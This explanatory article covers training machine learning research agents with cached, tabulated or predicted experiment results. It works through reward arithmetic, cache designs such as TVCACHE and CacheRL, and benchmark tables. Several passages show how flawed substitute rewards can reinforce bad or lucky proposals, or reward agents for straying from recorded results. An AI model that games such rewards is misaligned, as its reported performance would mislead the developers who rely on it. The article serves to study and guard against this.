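# Cached and simulated experiment results for training AI research agents

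## Why research agents are trained without running every experiment

A machine learning research agent is a language model that uses a computer to improve other machine learning models. Its task might be to lower the error of a small language model within a fixed training budget. The agent proposes a change, writes the code, runs the experiment, reads the result, revises its plan and repeats. Nathani, Madaan and colleagues describe the same cycle, and their MLGym framework includes 13 research tasks for such agents.

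Developers can improve a research agent by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts tasks many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the behaviour behind the better attempts more likely. This requires thousands of scores, but a machine learning experiment usually means training a model, which can occupy expensive processors for hours. Some developers therefore give the agent a result without running the experiment. The result may come from an archive of earlier runs, a statistical estimate, or a second language model that predicts the outcome. A *live run* is an experiment actually executed on hardware at the scale the task requires. A *substitute* is anything that returns an outcome without a live run. It is still unclear how much of what an agent learns from substitutes is true of real experiments and how much reflects the substitutes' errors.

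### The training loop

AIDE, an agent program that many later ones build on, is a simple example of the research cycle. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a search over a tree of programs. At each step, AIDE drafts a new program, debugs one that crashed, or makes a single improvement to one that works. Each new program requires one live run, after which a language model reads the printed output to determine whether the program crashed and what score it reached on data held back from training. AIDE starts with a few drafts, repairs broken programs up to a limit, and otherwise keeps improving the best one so far.

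*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the work among several components. One language model writes an idea in ordinary prose. Another turns the idea into changes to an existing codebase, drafting ten versions in parallel. A scheduler finds free GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the computing in machine learning), and a worker trains the model and uploads the logs. In one of the paper's two settings, the idea has to improve the training of a 124-million-parameter language model. Success is measured by validation loss, the model's prediction error on text it did not see in training, and lower is better.

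A language model that is only prompted to run experiments keeps the same weights however many it runs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) give this as the reason for using reinforcement learning, which updates the weights.

The model being trained is the *policy*, a rule for choosing the next action. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, including the agent's actions and the results it saw. To begin a training step, the trainer picks a task, often with a history of experiments already done on it. The policy produces a group of eight to a few hundred rollouts from this same starting point. They differ because the model samples its words with some randomness. Each rollout receives a reward, such as the improvement its experiment achieved. The trainer compares each reward with the group's average, then adjusts the model's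 weights to make the words in above-average rollouts more probable and those in below-average rollouts less probable. The adjusted policy then produces the next groups of rollouts.

### The price of a reward

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, estimated what this training loop would cost if every reward required a live run. In their example, the policy is updated 100 times, and each update uses 8 proposals from each of 32 starting points, for a total of 100 × 32 × 8 = 25,600 proposals. Evaluating a proposal means training a model, which takes about 45 GPU-hours on Nvidia's B200 chip for a modest model with 486 million parameters and 8 billion training tokens (word fragments). All the proposals together would take 25,600 × 45 = 1,152,000 GPU-hours. At their rate of $14.208 per GPU-hour, training one agent once would cost about $16.4 million.

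Buying more GPUs solves only part of the problem, because each update needs the policy that the previous one produced. A 45 GPU-hour run split across eight GPUs takes more than five and a half hours, so a hundred consecutive updates take over three weeks, even if more GPUs are available. The count also assumes one experiment per rollout, so an agent that runs ten needs ten times as many.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems avoids this problem because a program can check an answer with almost no compute. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) attribute the imbalance in research agents to differences in how text generation and experiments use hardware. A server generates text for many rollouts in batches, so one more rollout adds very little compute time. Each experiment needs its own isolated environment, loads its own data and trains its own model on GPUs that nothing else can use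 in the meantime. The compute time for experiments therefore grows in proportion to the number of rollouts and soon makes up most of the total.

With enough hardware, research agents can be trained on real experiments. Si and colleagues did this by cutting each language-model training run to 25 minutes, but one group of 128 ideas, at 8 GPUs each, still required 1,024 GPUs at once. *ML-Agent* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) saved time by training the policy on single steps instead of whole rollouts.

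### What a substitute has to get right

Since the trainer compares rewards only within a group, some errors in a substitute do no damage and others do a great deal. The quantity that matters is the *advantage* of a rollout, its reward minus the mean reward of its group:

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n) / n

Training makes a rollout more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how strong this effect is. The following example uses four proposals, A to D, with invented numbers. The reward is the *gain*, which is the improvement of a proposed change over a fixed reference configuration.

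| Where the rewards come from | Rewards of A, B, C, D | Mean | Advantages of A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live runs | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3 | −2, −1, +1, +2 |
| A predictor that adds 10 to every gain | 11, 12, 14, 15 | 13 | −2, −1, +1, +2 |
| A predictor that reverses the order | 5, 4, 2, 1 | 3 | +2, +1, −1, −2 |
| A predictor that overrates A alone, by 6 | 7, 2, 4, 5 | 4.5 | +2.5, −2.5, −0.5, +0.5 |

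A predictor that adds 10 to every reward also adds 10 to the mean, so the advantages stay the same and the policy learns exactly what it would have learned from live runs. A predictor that reverses the order of the rewards makes the policy favour A and avoid D, the opposite of what it should learn. Average error is therefore a poor guide to whether a substitute can train an agent, because the first predictor misses every gain by 10 and the second misses by only 3 on average.

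The last row is closer to the problem a builder should worry about. One bad prediction raises the mean, which changes the advantage of every proposal in the group. Proposal C now gets a negative advantage even though it is better than average, and the push toward D shrinks from 2 to 0.5.

A constant error cancels only if it reaches every reward in the group. Si and colleagues assign a reward of 0 to an idea whose code fails, so a predictor that inflated the rewards of working ideas and left the failures at 0 would widen the gap between them. Some training methods, including the one in *AutoLLMResearch* (Guo, Chawla and colleagues, 2026), also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With this division, a predictor that doubles every gain also does practically no harm. If a predictor gives all four proposals the same score, every advantage is zero and the agent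 learns nothing.

Researchers judge substitutes by several measures, and the predictor that overrates A can illustrate them.

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs of experiments in which the substitute ranks the better one higher. Four proposals make six pairs. This predictor orders the three pairs among B, C and D correctly and the three pairs that include A incorrectly. Its pairwise accuracy is therefore 3/6 = 0.5, the score expected from random guessing.

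*Spearman correlation* measures the agreement between two rankings, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Without ties, it equals 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Suppose the real order of four proposals from worst to best is A, B, C, D, and the predicted order is B, C, D, A. A is off by three places and the others by one each, so S = 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12 and the correlation is 1 − 72/60 = −0.2. Because the differences are squared, one large misplacement counts for more than several small ones.

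*Regret* is how far the chosen experiment's result falls short of the best available one. When the budget allows several choices, *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines regret as the best gain in the pool minus the best gain among the selected experiments. With a budget of one live run, the predictor in the example selects A. A's real gain is 1 and D's is 5, so the regret is 4. With a budget of two, the predictor selects A and D, the live runs reveal that D is better, and the regret is 0.

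### Kinds of substitute

The simplest substitute for running an experiment is to replay a stored result. The system saves what an action returned and returns it again when the same action recurs. Matching the command alone is not enough, because its output depends on what the agent did before. A test script, for example, prints something different after the agent edits the code. *TVCACHE* (Vijaya Kumar, Kataria et al., 2026) therefore reuses a stored output only when the agent's full history of tool calls matches a recorded sequence. Replayed results are real measurements, but they exist only for actions that an earlier rollout has already taken.

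A *result table* extends the idea by storing the results of experiments run in advance over a planned range of configurations. Guo and colleagues built one from more than a million GPU-hours of experiments. Their agent submits a configuration and receives its measured performance within seconds. The experiments still take compute, but they only have to be run once, and any number of later training runs can use the table.

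A *surrogate*, a statistical model fitted to past results, can fill gaps in the table by estimating the results of configurations that have not been run. Wang and colleagues use two simple surrogates for comparison. One takes the median gain of the past experiments most similar to the proposed one. The other, ridge regression, adds up weighted features of the proposed change, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Both base their estimates only on the features that their builder chose to record.

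An *outcome predictor* is a language model that takes a proposed experiment and predicts its log, its score, or which of several candidates will perform best. Ko and colleagues trained one that takes the program, the installed software packages, a description of the data and the time limit, and generates the text the program would print, including error messages. Lin and colleagues' predictor outputs only a single number, the gain. Of the four approaches, outcome predictors cover the widest range of experiments, but their results are the least closely tied to measurement. Wang and colleagues estimate that 16 predictions cost about $6.30, roughly 5% of the cost of one typical experiment in their collection. At that rate, the 25,600 evaluations in Lin and colleagues' example would cost around $10,000 instead of $16.4 million.

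The alternative to cached and simulated results is a smaller real run, with a smaller model, less data or a shorter training time. *Fidelity* is the term for how closely such a run matches the full experiment. Because the code is actually executed, crashes show up and nobody has to guess what an unusual new idea would do. But the best method at small scale may not be the best at large scale. Si and colleagues warn that their best ideas may not carry over to larger models or other data, and Guo and colleagues treat the shift in the best settings between scales as a central difficulty.

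### How the agent's freedom limits the choice

Which options on this list a builder can use depends on what the agent may do. Suppose the agent controls four settings with ten possible values each. A table can hold all 10,000 combinations. At 45 GPU-hours per experiment, filling it would take 450,000 GPU-hours, which is a reason to use experiments that need less compute, or to run a sample and fit a surrogate to predict the rest. A fifth setting would multiply the number of combinations by ten. The tasks of Guo and colleagues are of this kind, with the agent choosing such things as the number of layers, the learning rate, the batch size or the proportions of a data mixture.

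When an agent can write arbitrary code, its possible experiments can't all be listed and run in advance. Si and colleagues put no limit on the scope of ideas, and they had a language model sort the proposals from one of their searches into those that only change existing settings and those that need new code. New code was needed for 96% of Claude 4.5 Opus's ideas in one research environment and 91% in the other. The figures were 95% and 85% for GPT-5, and 59% and 69% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A table of results for different combinations of settings would have had no entry for most of these ideas. Replaying earlier rollouts also helps little as long as the agent keeps writing programs that none of them contained. The result then has to come from an outcome predictor or a real run at some scale.

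Lin and colleagues take a middle course. Their agent may combine any number of changes to a training recipe and choose numerical values within set ranges, while the model size, data and training budget stay fixed. There are far too many combinations to tabulate, but each proposal is a list of changed settings, which is probably easier to judge than a few hundred lines of unfamiliar code. Limiting what the agent may do makes a substitute for real experiments easier to build and check, but it also means the agent gets no practice in inventing kinds of changes outside those limits.

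### Rewards in training and advice in search

A substitute for running experiments can supply rewards while an agent is being trained. It can also help a trained agent choose which experiments to run. These uses are easy to confuse because both involve a model that predicts experiment results, and papers on both report the same measures of accuracy.

MLE-World, the system of Ko and colleagues, uses predictions to search for better programs, without changing the agent's weights. At each step the agent has four candidate programs, the predictor forecasts the output of each, and the system picks one to pursue. With all safeguards on, it generally runs that program when the predictor's confidence is low and otherwise continues from the forecast. It always runs a program with a new best predicted score, because the final submission has to rest on a verified result. Wang and colleagues test prediction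 in a similar role, using it to select 3 experiments out of 16. In search, a wrong forecast wastes a run, misdirects a revision or makes the system pass over a good program. Running an overrated program reveals its true score.

When forecasts are used as training rewards, their errors affect the agent's weights, and no live run corrects them unless the builder adds one. The predictor that overrates proposal A has zero regret when it is used to choose two proposals for live runs, but when it is used to assign rewards, it gives the largest positive advantage, +2.5, to the worst of the four proposals.

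Repeated updates make matters worse, because training changes what the agent proposes. A predictor might rank one bad type of proposal above everything else but order all other pairs correctly. If that type makes up 5% of past proposals, 9.5% of random pairs contain one proposal of that type and one of another. The predictor gets only those pairs wrong, so its pairwise accuracy on the archive is high, at 0.905. Training on its scores then favours the bad type. Once half of the agent's proposals are of that type, half of all pairs are mixed and accuracy falls to 0.5, even though the predictor hasn't changed. At 95%, accuracy is back at 0.905, because about 90% of pairs now contain two bad proposals.

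Lin and colleagues saw this kind of decline in a predictor whose stock of past results they left fixed. Its pairwise accuracy on the agent's current proposals fell from 0.72 early in training to 0.37 late in training, which is worse than guessing. Testing the predictor on past records, or finding that it worked well in search with an agent whose weights were fixed, would not have revealed the decline. Evaluating a predictor for use in training requires live runs of the proposals the policy makes as it learns.

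## Reusing results from earlier runs and logs

A stored result is most realistic when the agent repeats an action that an earlier rollout took in exactly the same state, but establishing that the states match is hard.

### Matching the whole history

If an agent prints a file, edits it and prints it again, a cache that uses only the command as its key returns the old text the second time, because the two print commands are identical. The agent may conclude that its edit failed, or keep reasoning about code that no longer exists. TVCACHE, a system by Vijaya Kumar and colleagues, prevents this error through history matching.

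TVCACHE keeps a tree for each training task. The root is the clean sandbox, the isolated computing environment where every rollout on that task begins. Each node below the root holds one tool call, its output and sometimes a snapshot, a saved copy of the sandbox just after the call. A path down the tree is a sequence of calls that some rollout made. All rollouts on the task share the tree, and it persists between training steps, so it gains paths as training continues.

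When the agent makes a call, the system finds the longest path from the tree's root that matches the start of the rollout's full sequence of calls, including the new one. If the whole sequence matches, the system returns the stored output within milliseconds. If only part of it matches, the system copies the snapshot at the last matching node, executes the remaining calls in that copy and adds the new result to the tree. If that node has no snapshot, the system starts a new sandbox and executes the whole sequence from the beginning.

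Saving a snapshot of the sandbox after every call would take too much time and storage. TVCACHE saves one only when executing the call again would take longer than saving and restoring the sandbox, so it saves a snapshot after a long compilation but not after a quick file read.

Such strict matching misses some results that would have been safe to reuse. For example, two rollouts that read the same two files in opposite orders end up in the same state with different histories. A builder can mark tools as never changing the sandbox, and the system then ignores calls to them when it compares histories. By default, it treats every call as changing the sandbox, which is sensible for shell commands.

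Vijaya Kumar and colleagues tested the system on Linux terminal tasks, database queries and questions about videos. Tools took up 43% of rollout time on the terminal tasks, 7% on the database queries and 12% on the videos. Average hit rates were 14–25% on the terminal tasks, 33% on the database queries and 64% on the videos, with a peak above 70% on the videos. Every video rollout was instructed to load and preprocess the video first, which made those calls easy to reuse. Tools that took a question in ordinary English had the lowest hit rates, because any rewording counted as a new call.

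The median time per tool call fell by a factor of up to 6.9, from 18.68 to 2.70 seconds on the harder terminal tasks. Stored results can't explain most of that drop, because only 14% of calls in that setting were hits, so the typical call was a miss. In further experiments, the same researchers traced most of the gain to sandboxes that the system had started before the rollouts needed them. For the database queries, a hit took 6.5 milliseconds instead of 56.6. At a 33% hit rate, this lowers the average to about 40 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.4 times rather than the 2.9 times given in the paper.

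Training reward curves were nearly the same with and without the cache. But none of the workloads involved training a model, and a research agent would use such a cache rather differently.

### An agent that edits a training script

In this example, an agent has to lower the validation loss of a small language model. One rollout has finished, and a second begins from the same starting point. The losses are invented.

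| Call | Finished rollout | New rollout | Outcome for the new rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Print the training script | Print the training script | Hit |
| 2 | Run the script (loss 3.30) | Run the script | Hit, loss 3.30 |
| 3 | Set the learning rate to 0.002 | Set the learning rate to 0.003 | Miss, the edit takes a moment |
| 4 | Run the script (loss 3.26) | Run the script | Miss, a new training run |

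The fourth call is the same command in both rollouts, but it follows a different edit, so the stored loss of 3.26 belongs to a different experiment. A one-line edit may do nothing, if it only changes a comment, or it may make training fail completely. Matching on history requires a new run in either case, but with the snapshot after call 2, the system at least doesn't have to run the unmodified script again.

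A cache avoids more training runs when the rollouts have more experiments in common. Suppose eight rollouts each run the unmodified script once and one different modified version. That takes 16 training runs without a cache and 9 with one, provided the other seven rollouts wait for the first result. If each rollout tries five modifications, the cache only reduces 48 runs to 41. Most repeated calls come at the start, before the agent has proposed any changes, but most of the compute goes to new experiments.

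### State that the history leaves out

TVCACHE's guarantee assumes that a tool's output depends only on its arguments and the state of the sandbox. Matching histories also suggest, but don't prove, that the states match. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) tested how well recorded actions reproduce a state by rerunning the code from 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. With settings reconstructed from the records, 42 reruns matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test verdict. When Liu and Lu also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 matched.

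Most of the extra mismatches were differences in printed messages about expired login tokens. When the comparison covered only the databases and verdicts, the gap between the two methods shrank from 26 cases to 4. The message differences matter less to someone who only needs the final state than they do for training, because an agent may react to the changed text. In one case, two reconstructions agreed on everything Liu and Lu checked except the position of the random-number generator. The same call then printed the same reply in both but wrote different data. A training script also uses random numbers to set the initial weights and shuffle the data, so unless it sets its own seed, the generator's position is part of the state.

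For terminal tasks, TVCACHE's snapshots save files, environment variables and the current directory, but not running programs. If an agent starts a long training run in the background, a later rollout that resumes from a snapshot taken during the run will have the partial log, but the training will no longer be running.

*BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa et al., 2026) extended the approach to running processes and their memory. It also guesses an agent's next calls and begins executing them early. On desktop tasks, stored states and correct guesses together covered 40% of calls in the first pass and 65% by the third. The share dropped in the fifth pass, when the updated policy had begun to make calls that earlier rollouts hadn't. A research agent that is learning to propose better experiments should produce a similar drop, and each miss may require hours of GPU time.

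These problems are smaller when a rollout reuses its own stored results. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a log of every command and result, which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used when its cluster interrupted a training job. The sandbox stayed alive, and the resumed rollout received the recorded results of the commands it had already completed. This also avoided the damage that running some commands twice would do. According to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), from version 4.1 onward the company kept the whole rollout outside the interruptible GPU job, so it no longer needed to replay results.

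### Accepting a similar call

TVCACHE can always execute a call that it hasn't stored. A system without live execution needs another way to handle these calls. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed list of responses isn't enough once the agent asks something different.

Islam, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *CacheRL*, chose to return the closest result available. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to use tools for such things as weather, finance and web search. The cache held 40,850 results from 1,185 tools, all taken from recorded conversations. Each call went through up to three levels of matching:

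- An *exact* match has the same tool and the same arguments. About 50% of calls had one.
- A *similar* match has the same tool and overlapping arguments. The measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of elements two sets share divided by the number of distinct elements in both together. This level covered about 17% of calls.
- The remaining 33% received *any stored result for that tool*, whatever the arguments.

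An "exact" match is less strict here than in TVCACHE because the key doesn't include the history of earlier tool calls. This does little harm when the tool looks up the weather in a given city, but an agent that edits files can again receive a file's old contents.

Similar matches cause their own errors. In one of the paper's examples, the agent asks for the weather in San Francisco and gets the weather in San Jose. It converts the temperature to Celsius correctly and gives a wrong answer. Penalising the agent would discourage a sensible sequence of actions, so Islam and colleagues adjusted the reward to the quality of the match:

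R = α × (answer score) + (1 − α) × (process score)

GPT-5 gives the answer score by comparing the final answer with a reference. The process score comes from fixed rules that check, for example, that the tool names are valid and the answer is not empty. The weight α is 0.6 if every call in the rollout had an exact match, 0.3 if the worst match was only similar, and 0.1 if any call received an arbitrary result for its tool.

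This avoids penalizing the agent for bad data, but it also rewards the agent more for straying from the cache. The average answer score in training was 0.34 and the average process score 0.94. A rollout with those scores gets a reward of 0.6 × 0.34 + 0.4 × 0.94 = 0.58 if all its matches were exact. If it received a single arbitrary result, the same scores give 0.1 × 0.34 + 0.9 × 0.94 = 0.88. If both rollouts are in one group, training reinforces the one with the unmatched call. The measured average rewards also rise, from 0.63 for exact matches to 0.73 for similar ones and 0.81 for arbitrary results. Islam and colleagues regard the higher figures as a stable signal about process, but a research agent would be rewarded more for proposing experiments that nobody had run, however bad the proposals were.

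On 120 held-out tasks, the full system reached a validation reward of 0.779. Without the adjustment for match quality, it reached 0.645, 17.2% lower. Some of that difference may come from the scoring rule rather than better behaviour, because the validation reward also combines answer and process scores. Before any reinforcement learning, the version that introduced the adjustment already scored 0.711, compared with 0.607 for the preceding version. Allowing only exact matches gave 0.542, because half of the rollouts failed.

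Reinforcement learning added little. Supervised training alone, in which the model imitates recorded examples, reached 0.756. None of the changes tried (more data, more trainable weights and less noisy rewards) produced a sustained improvement over that starting point. Islam and colleagues blame the quality of the cached results and recommend live tools as the next step. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't train a comparison model on live tools, and a process score of 0.94 left little room for improvement.

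Approximate matching would do more damage in the training-script example. When the agent edits the learning rate and then runs the script, it uses the same command that produced the baseline, so a cache that ignores history returns the baseline loss of 3.30 as an exact match. Every edit appears to have no effect, all rollouts earn the same reward, and the agent learns nothing about which edits work.

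Putting the learning rate in the command doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the cache holds a run with the four-word command "python train.py --lr 0.002", and the agent tries 0.003. The two commands share three words out of five distinct ones, so their similarity is 0.6. A learning rate of 0.3 also gives a similarity of 0.6, although it is 150 times the stored value and would probably ruin the training run. Both proposals would receive the loss of 3.26. An agent trained this way could learn to write commands that resemble a successful one, with no penalty for a disastrous number in them. (Some result tables match an invalid configuration to its nearest entry, but there the distance can at least reflect the size of the numbers.)

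### Actions nobody took

A log records what happened after a particular action in a particular state. If earlier rollouts tried learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 on the same script, their logs are good evidence about which of the two works better on that script, but they contain no measurement for 0.003. A language model trained on execution logs can estimate the result for 0.003, but then the agent is learning from a prediction.

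Averages over a log can mislead even about actions that appear in it. If an earlier agent added dropout, a technique against overfitting, only when it saw signs of overfitting, the logged gains from dropout would be large. A new agent that learned from them might add dropout everywhere, even though the log has no runs showing what dropout does to a model that isn't overfitting.

Longer rollouts add a further problem, because one changed action alters everything after it. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how quickly this happens on software-repair tasks. She ran an agent to the end, rebuilt its state at 30% or 70% through the run, and let a different language model continue from there. As a control, the original model also continued from the same point. Rebuilding the state worked well, with 99.99% of 11,702 repeated commands returning the same success or error code.

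Switching models changed 61–94% of the remaining actions, measured by edit distance, depending on the direction and timing of the switch. After an early switch from the smaller model to the larger one, only about 3% of the states in the original log still applied. Some of this divergence was noise, since only 27% still applied when the smaller model continued its own run. When the larger model continued its own run, 74% still applied, and an early switch to the smaller model reduced this to 8%.

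Gonuguntla then used the logs to predict whether a switched run would solve its task. The predictions agreed with the real outcomes in at least 96% of cases, but only because nearly every run failed. In all five cases where either the predicted or the real outcome was a success, the prediction was wrong. Five cases from weak agents are limited evidence, but they show that a high agreement rate can hide errors on the results a trainer would want to reward.

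Her experiment replaced the whole model, which is a bigger change than a single policy update, but many updates together can change an agent's behavior considerably. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, applies the argument to any component that affects an agent's next action. It recommends running the remaining steps instead of replaying recorded ones, unless someone has validated replay for that component.

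Statisticians have a standard correction for learning about one policy from another's logs, called importance sampling. It gives each logged rollout a weight, the product over all its steps of

(probability of the action under the new policy) / (probability under the old policy)

so that rollouts typical of the new policy count for more. Gonuguntla gives two reasons why this works poorly for language-model agents. The weights become extreme over many steps. If the new policy is half as likely as the old one to take each of ten actions, the weight is about 0.001, and if it is 1.5 times as likely, the weight is about 58. A handful of rollouts then determines the whole estimate. The method also requires the old policy to have had a reasonable chance of taking every action that the new one might take. With free text or code, most new proposals had almost no chance of appearing in the log, and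 no weight can bring in a result that isn't there.

### One stored outcome for a whole group

A cached result can distort training even when it correctly measures the right experiment. Training the same model with different random seeds gives different scores, and a cache gives every rollout the first score it stored, whereas live runs would give each rollout its own random draw. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between seeds was roughly twice the benchmark's sampling error. *SERA* (2026) reports a median standard deviation of 1.2% between runs in experiments on coding agents, a field where typical improvements are 1–3%. It also reports cases in which different seeds reversed the ranking of two methods.

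*Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates* (Gupta, 2026) shows that sharing a draw can push the policy in the wrong direction. In its example, action A always earns 0.9, while action B earns 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. B averages 0.8, so A is better. A change to a training recipe could behave like B if it usually helps a little but sometimes makes the run fail.

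For example, two rollouts in a group of four might choose A and two might choose B, with both B rollouts receiving the same stored result. If B succeeds, the rewards are 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.95. If B fails, they are 0.9, 0.9, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.45.

| Shared result of B | Probability | Advantage of B | Advantage of B divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | +0.05 | +1 |
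| 0 | 0.2 | −0.45 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.05 | +0.6 |

Without dividing by the standard deviation, B's rare but large losses outweigh its frequent small wins, and training correctly moves the policy away from B. The division makes every win and loss the same size. Since B wins four times out of five, training then moves the policy towards B, even though it is the worse action.

Independent draws don't always prevent this. In Gupta's calculations, with both actions equally likely and the division in place, the average update is in the wrong direction for groups of up to 16 rollouts, even when every rollout has its own draw. At 32 and 64 rollouts, independent draws correct the direction. A shared draw still doesn't, because a larger group only adds copies of the same result, which carry no new information about B.

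To see whether real software behaves this way, Gupta ran TVCACHE's code with 32 scripted rollouts, half calling a tool with a constant output and half calling one whose output varied. The system executed only two calls, and all 16 rollouts that called the varying tool received its first result. TVCACHE's guarantee covers only tools whose output depends entirely on state and arguments, so this behavior doesn't contradict it. Gupta did not measure the effect on training a language model. His mathematical model draws a fresh result for every group, so good and bad luck average out over time. But TVCACHE keeps its results between training steps, so a lucky first run of a bad experiment could keep earning high rewards for as long as it stays in the cache.

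Omitting the division by the standard deviation corrects the average direction of the updates in Gupta's model, but they remain noisier than with independent draws. Giving each rollout its own cache entry makes the draws independent again, but in his test it also brought the number of real calls back to 32. A builder can compromise by storing several runs of each experiment and picking one at random for each rollout. This takes more compute at the start but still allows reuse.

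## Building a table of results and filling its gaps

A complete result table, unlike a cache, contains a result for every experiment the agent may propose, because the builder has run them all in advance.

### From search space to table

The method comes from neural architecture search, the automated search for good neural network designs. Researchers in that field also had to train each candidate network to see how well it performed. *NAS-Bench-101* (Ying, Klein and colleagues, 2019) was the field's first public table of training results.

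Every network in the table sorts small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. The networks share one overall layout and differ only in the cell, a small block of operations that occurs nine times in each network. A cell has at most seven nodes and nine connections. Two of the nodes are the input and the output, and each of the others performs one of three operations. There are 2^21 × 3^5 (about 510 million) possible descriptions of a cell, but nearly all are invalid or equivalent to another one. *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2022) gives the number of distinct networks as 423,624. A query first converts the proposed cell into a code shared by all equivalent descriptions, so it finds the right entry whichever description the searcher used.

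Ying and colleagues trained all the networks with a single recipe, tuned for the best average accuracy on 50 random networks. They trained each of the 423,624 networks from three random seeds for 4, 12, 36 and 108 epochs (passes through the training data). These roughly 5.1 million training runs took more than 100 years of computing time on Google's TPU chips. They ran each length separately, although saving intermediate scores from the longest runs would have taken less computing time, because the learning rate falls to zero during a run and scores taken while it is still high are noisy and predict the final result poorly.

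For each run, the table stores the accuracy on training, validation and test images, the training time and the number of parameters. A query returns one of the three runs at random, so a search algorithm is exposed to some of the noise of live runs. The algorithm may use only validation accuracy to guide its search. Its score is the regret of its final network, calculated from mean test accuracy. The table let Ying and colleagues run several search algorithms 500 times each, which would otherwise have taken over 900 TPU-years.

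*NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020) covers fewer networks in more detail. Each cell has six connections with five possible operations each, which gives 5^6 = 15,625 cells. Dong and Yang trained all of them on three image datasets and stored the loss and accuracy after every epoch. Many of the cells are equivalent, and *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks* (Zela, Siems and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of distinct ones as 6,466. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025), a paper on optimization methods, still lists both tables among its test problems.

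An entry is valid only for the training recipe that produced it. Ying and colleagues tested how much this matters on smaller tables that contain every network under many training settings. The ranking under one shared recipe had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with the ranking in which each network had its own best settings, so a shared recipe seems a reasonable way to save compute. But it prevents the agent from choosing the recipe, which may matter more than the choice of network. Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, cite a case on CIFAR-10 in which improving the training recipe added 3% accuracy and choosing the best architecture added less than 1%.

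### Tables of language-model training runs

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 3,700 language models from scratch for *Predictable Scale*, using nearly a million Nvidia H800 GPU-hours, or about 270 per model. They mainly varied the learning rate and the batch size, which is the amount of text a model processes between updates of its weights. The basic grid has eight learning rates from about 0.0007 to 0.008 and eight batch sizes from 32,768 to about 4.2 million tokens, so a full grid takes 64 runs for each combination of model size and amount of data.

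For a given model size and amount of data, the loss formed a single bowl with a flat bottom. Li and colleagues fitted a formula, the Step Law, to the position of the lowest point:

learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307

batch size in tokens = 0.58 × D^0.571

where N is the number of parameters, not counting the embedding layer, and D is the number of training tokens. With a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the formula gives a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch of about 1.1 million tokens. Li and colleagues had left this size out of the fit and trained 120 models there as a check. The loss at the predicted settings was 0.09% above the best they found, while earlier formulas missed by 0.37% to 0.95%. The formula only locates the best settings, so a trainer who wants to score an agent's poor proposals still needs the measured losses or a surrogate fitted to them.

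*HW-GPT-Bench* (Sukthanker, Zela and colleagues, 2024) covers GPT-2-style language models with up to 1.55 billion parameters. The architectural choices include the model's width, the number of layers and, separately for each layer, the number of attention heads and the size of the feed-forward network. Because the per-layer choices multiply, each of the seven search spaces contains between 10^12 and 10^48 possible models, from which Sukthanker and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000.

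Training 70,000 language models separately would have taken far too much compute, so they trained one shared network per space, as large as the largest model in it. Each training step updated the weights used by the largest model, the smallest and two random ones. To score a candidate, they took its part of the shared weights and measured perplexity, a form of prediction error, on held-out text. For the smallest space, training the shared network took 16 A100 GPU-days and scoring the sample took 32. For the largest, training took 240 and scoring took 128.

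They then fitted a small neural network to 8,000 of the scores in each space, and its predictions for the other 2,000 had a rank correlation above 0.90 with the measured scores. But the measured scores come from shared weights, so the correlation doesn't show whether the candidates would rank in the same order if trained separately. This matters for research agents because Guo and colleagues train theirs on a table built partly from HW-GPT-Bench.

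### Paying an agent for luck

Suppose a table holds 1,000 configurations that are all equally good, and accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. If the table stores one run of each, any differences between entries are due to chance. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best entry looks 3.24 × 0.2 = 0.65 points better than it is. Averaging three seeds per configuration divides the standard deviation by √3, which reduces the overestimate to 0.37 points.

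| Equally good configurations | One seed | Mean of 3 seeds | Mean of 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

If an agent's reward is the best score it finds in the table, it is rewarded for luck. When an agent reruns a lucky configuration live, the score usually falls back to its true level, but a table, like a cache, returns the same inflated score every time.

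The problem is smaller when configurations differ more in true quality. If true quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the highest of 1,000 single-run scores is about 2.05 points above the average, and 0.20 of that is luck. If the standard deviation is 0.2 points, the lead is 0.92 points and half of it is luck. A table as a whole may resemble the first case while its best entries resemble the second, and an agent spends more of its time among those entries as it improves.

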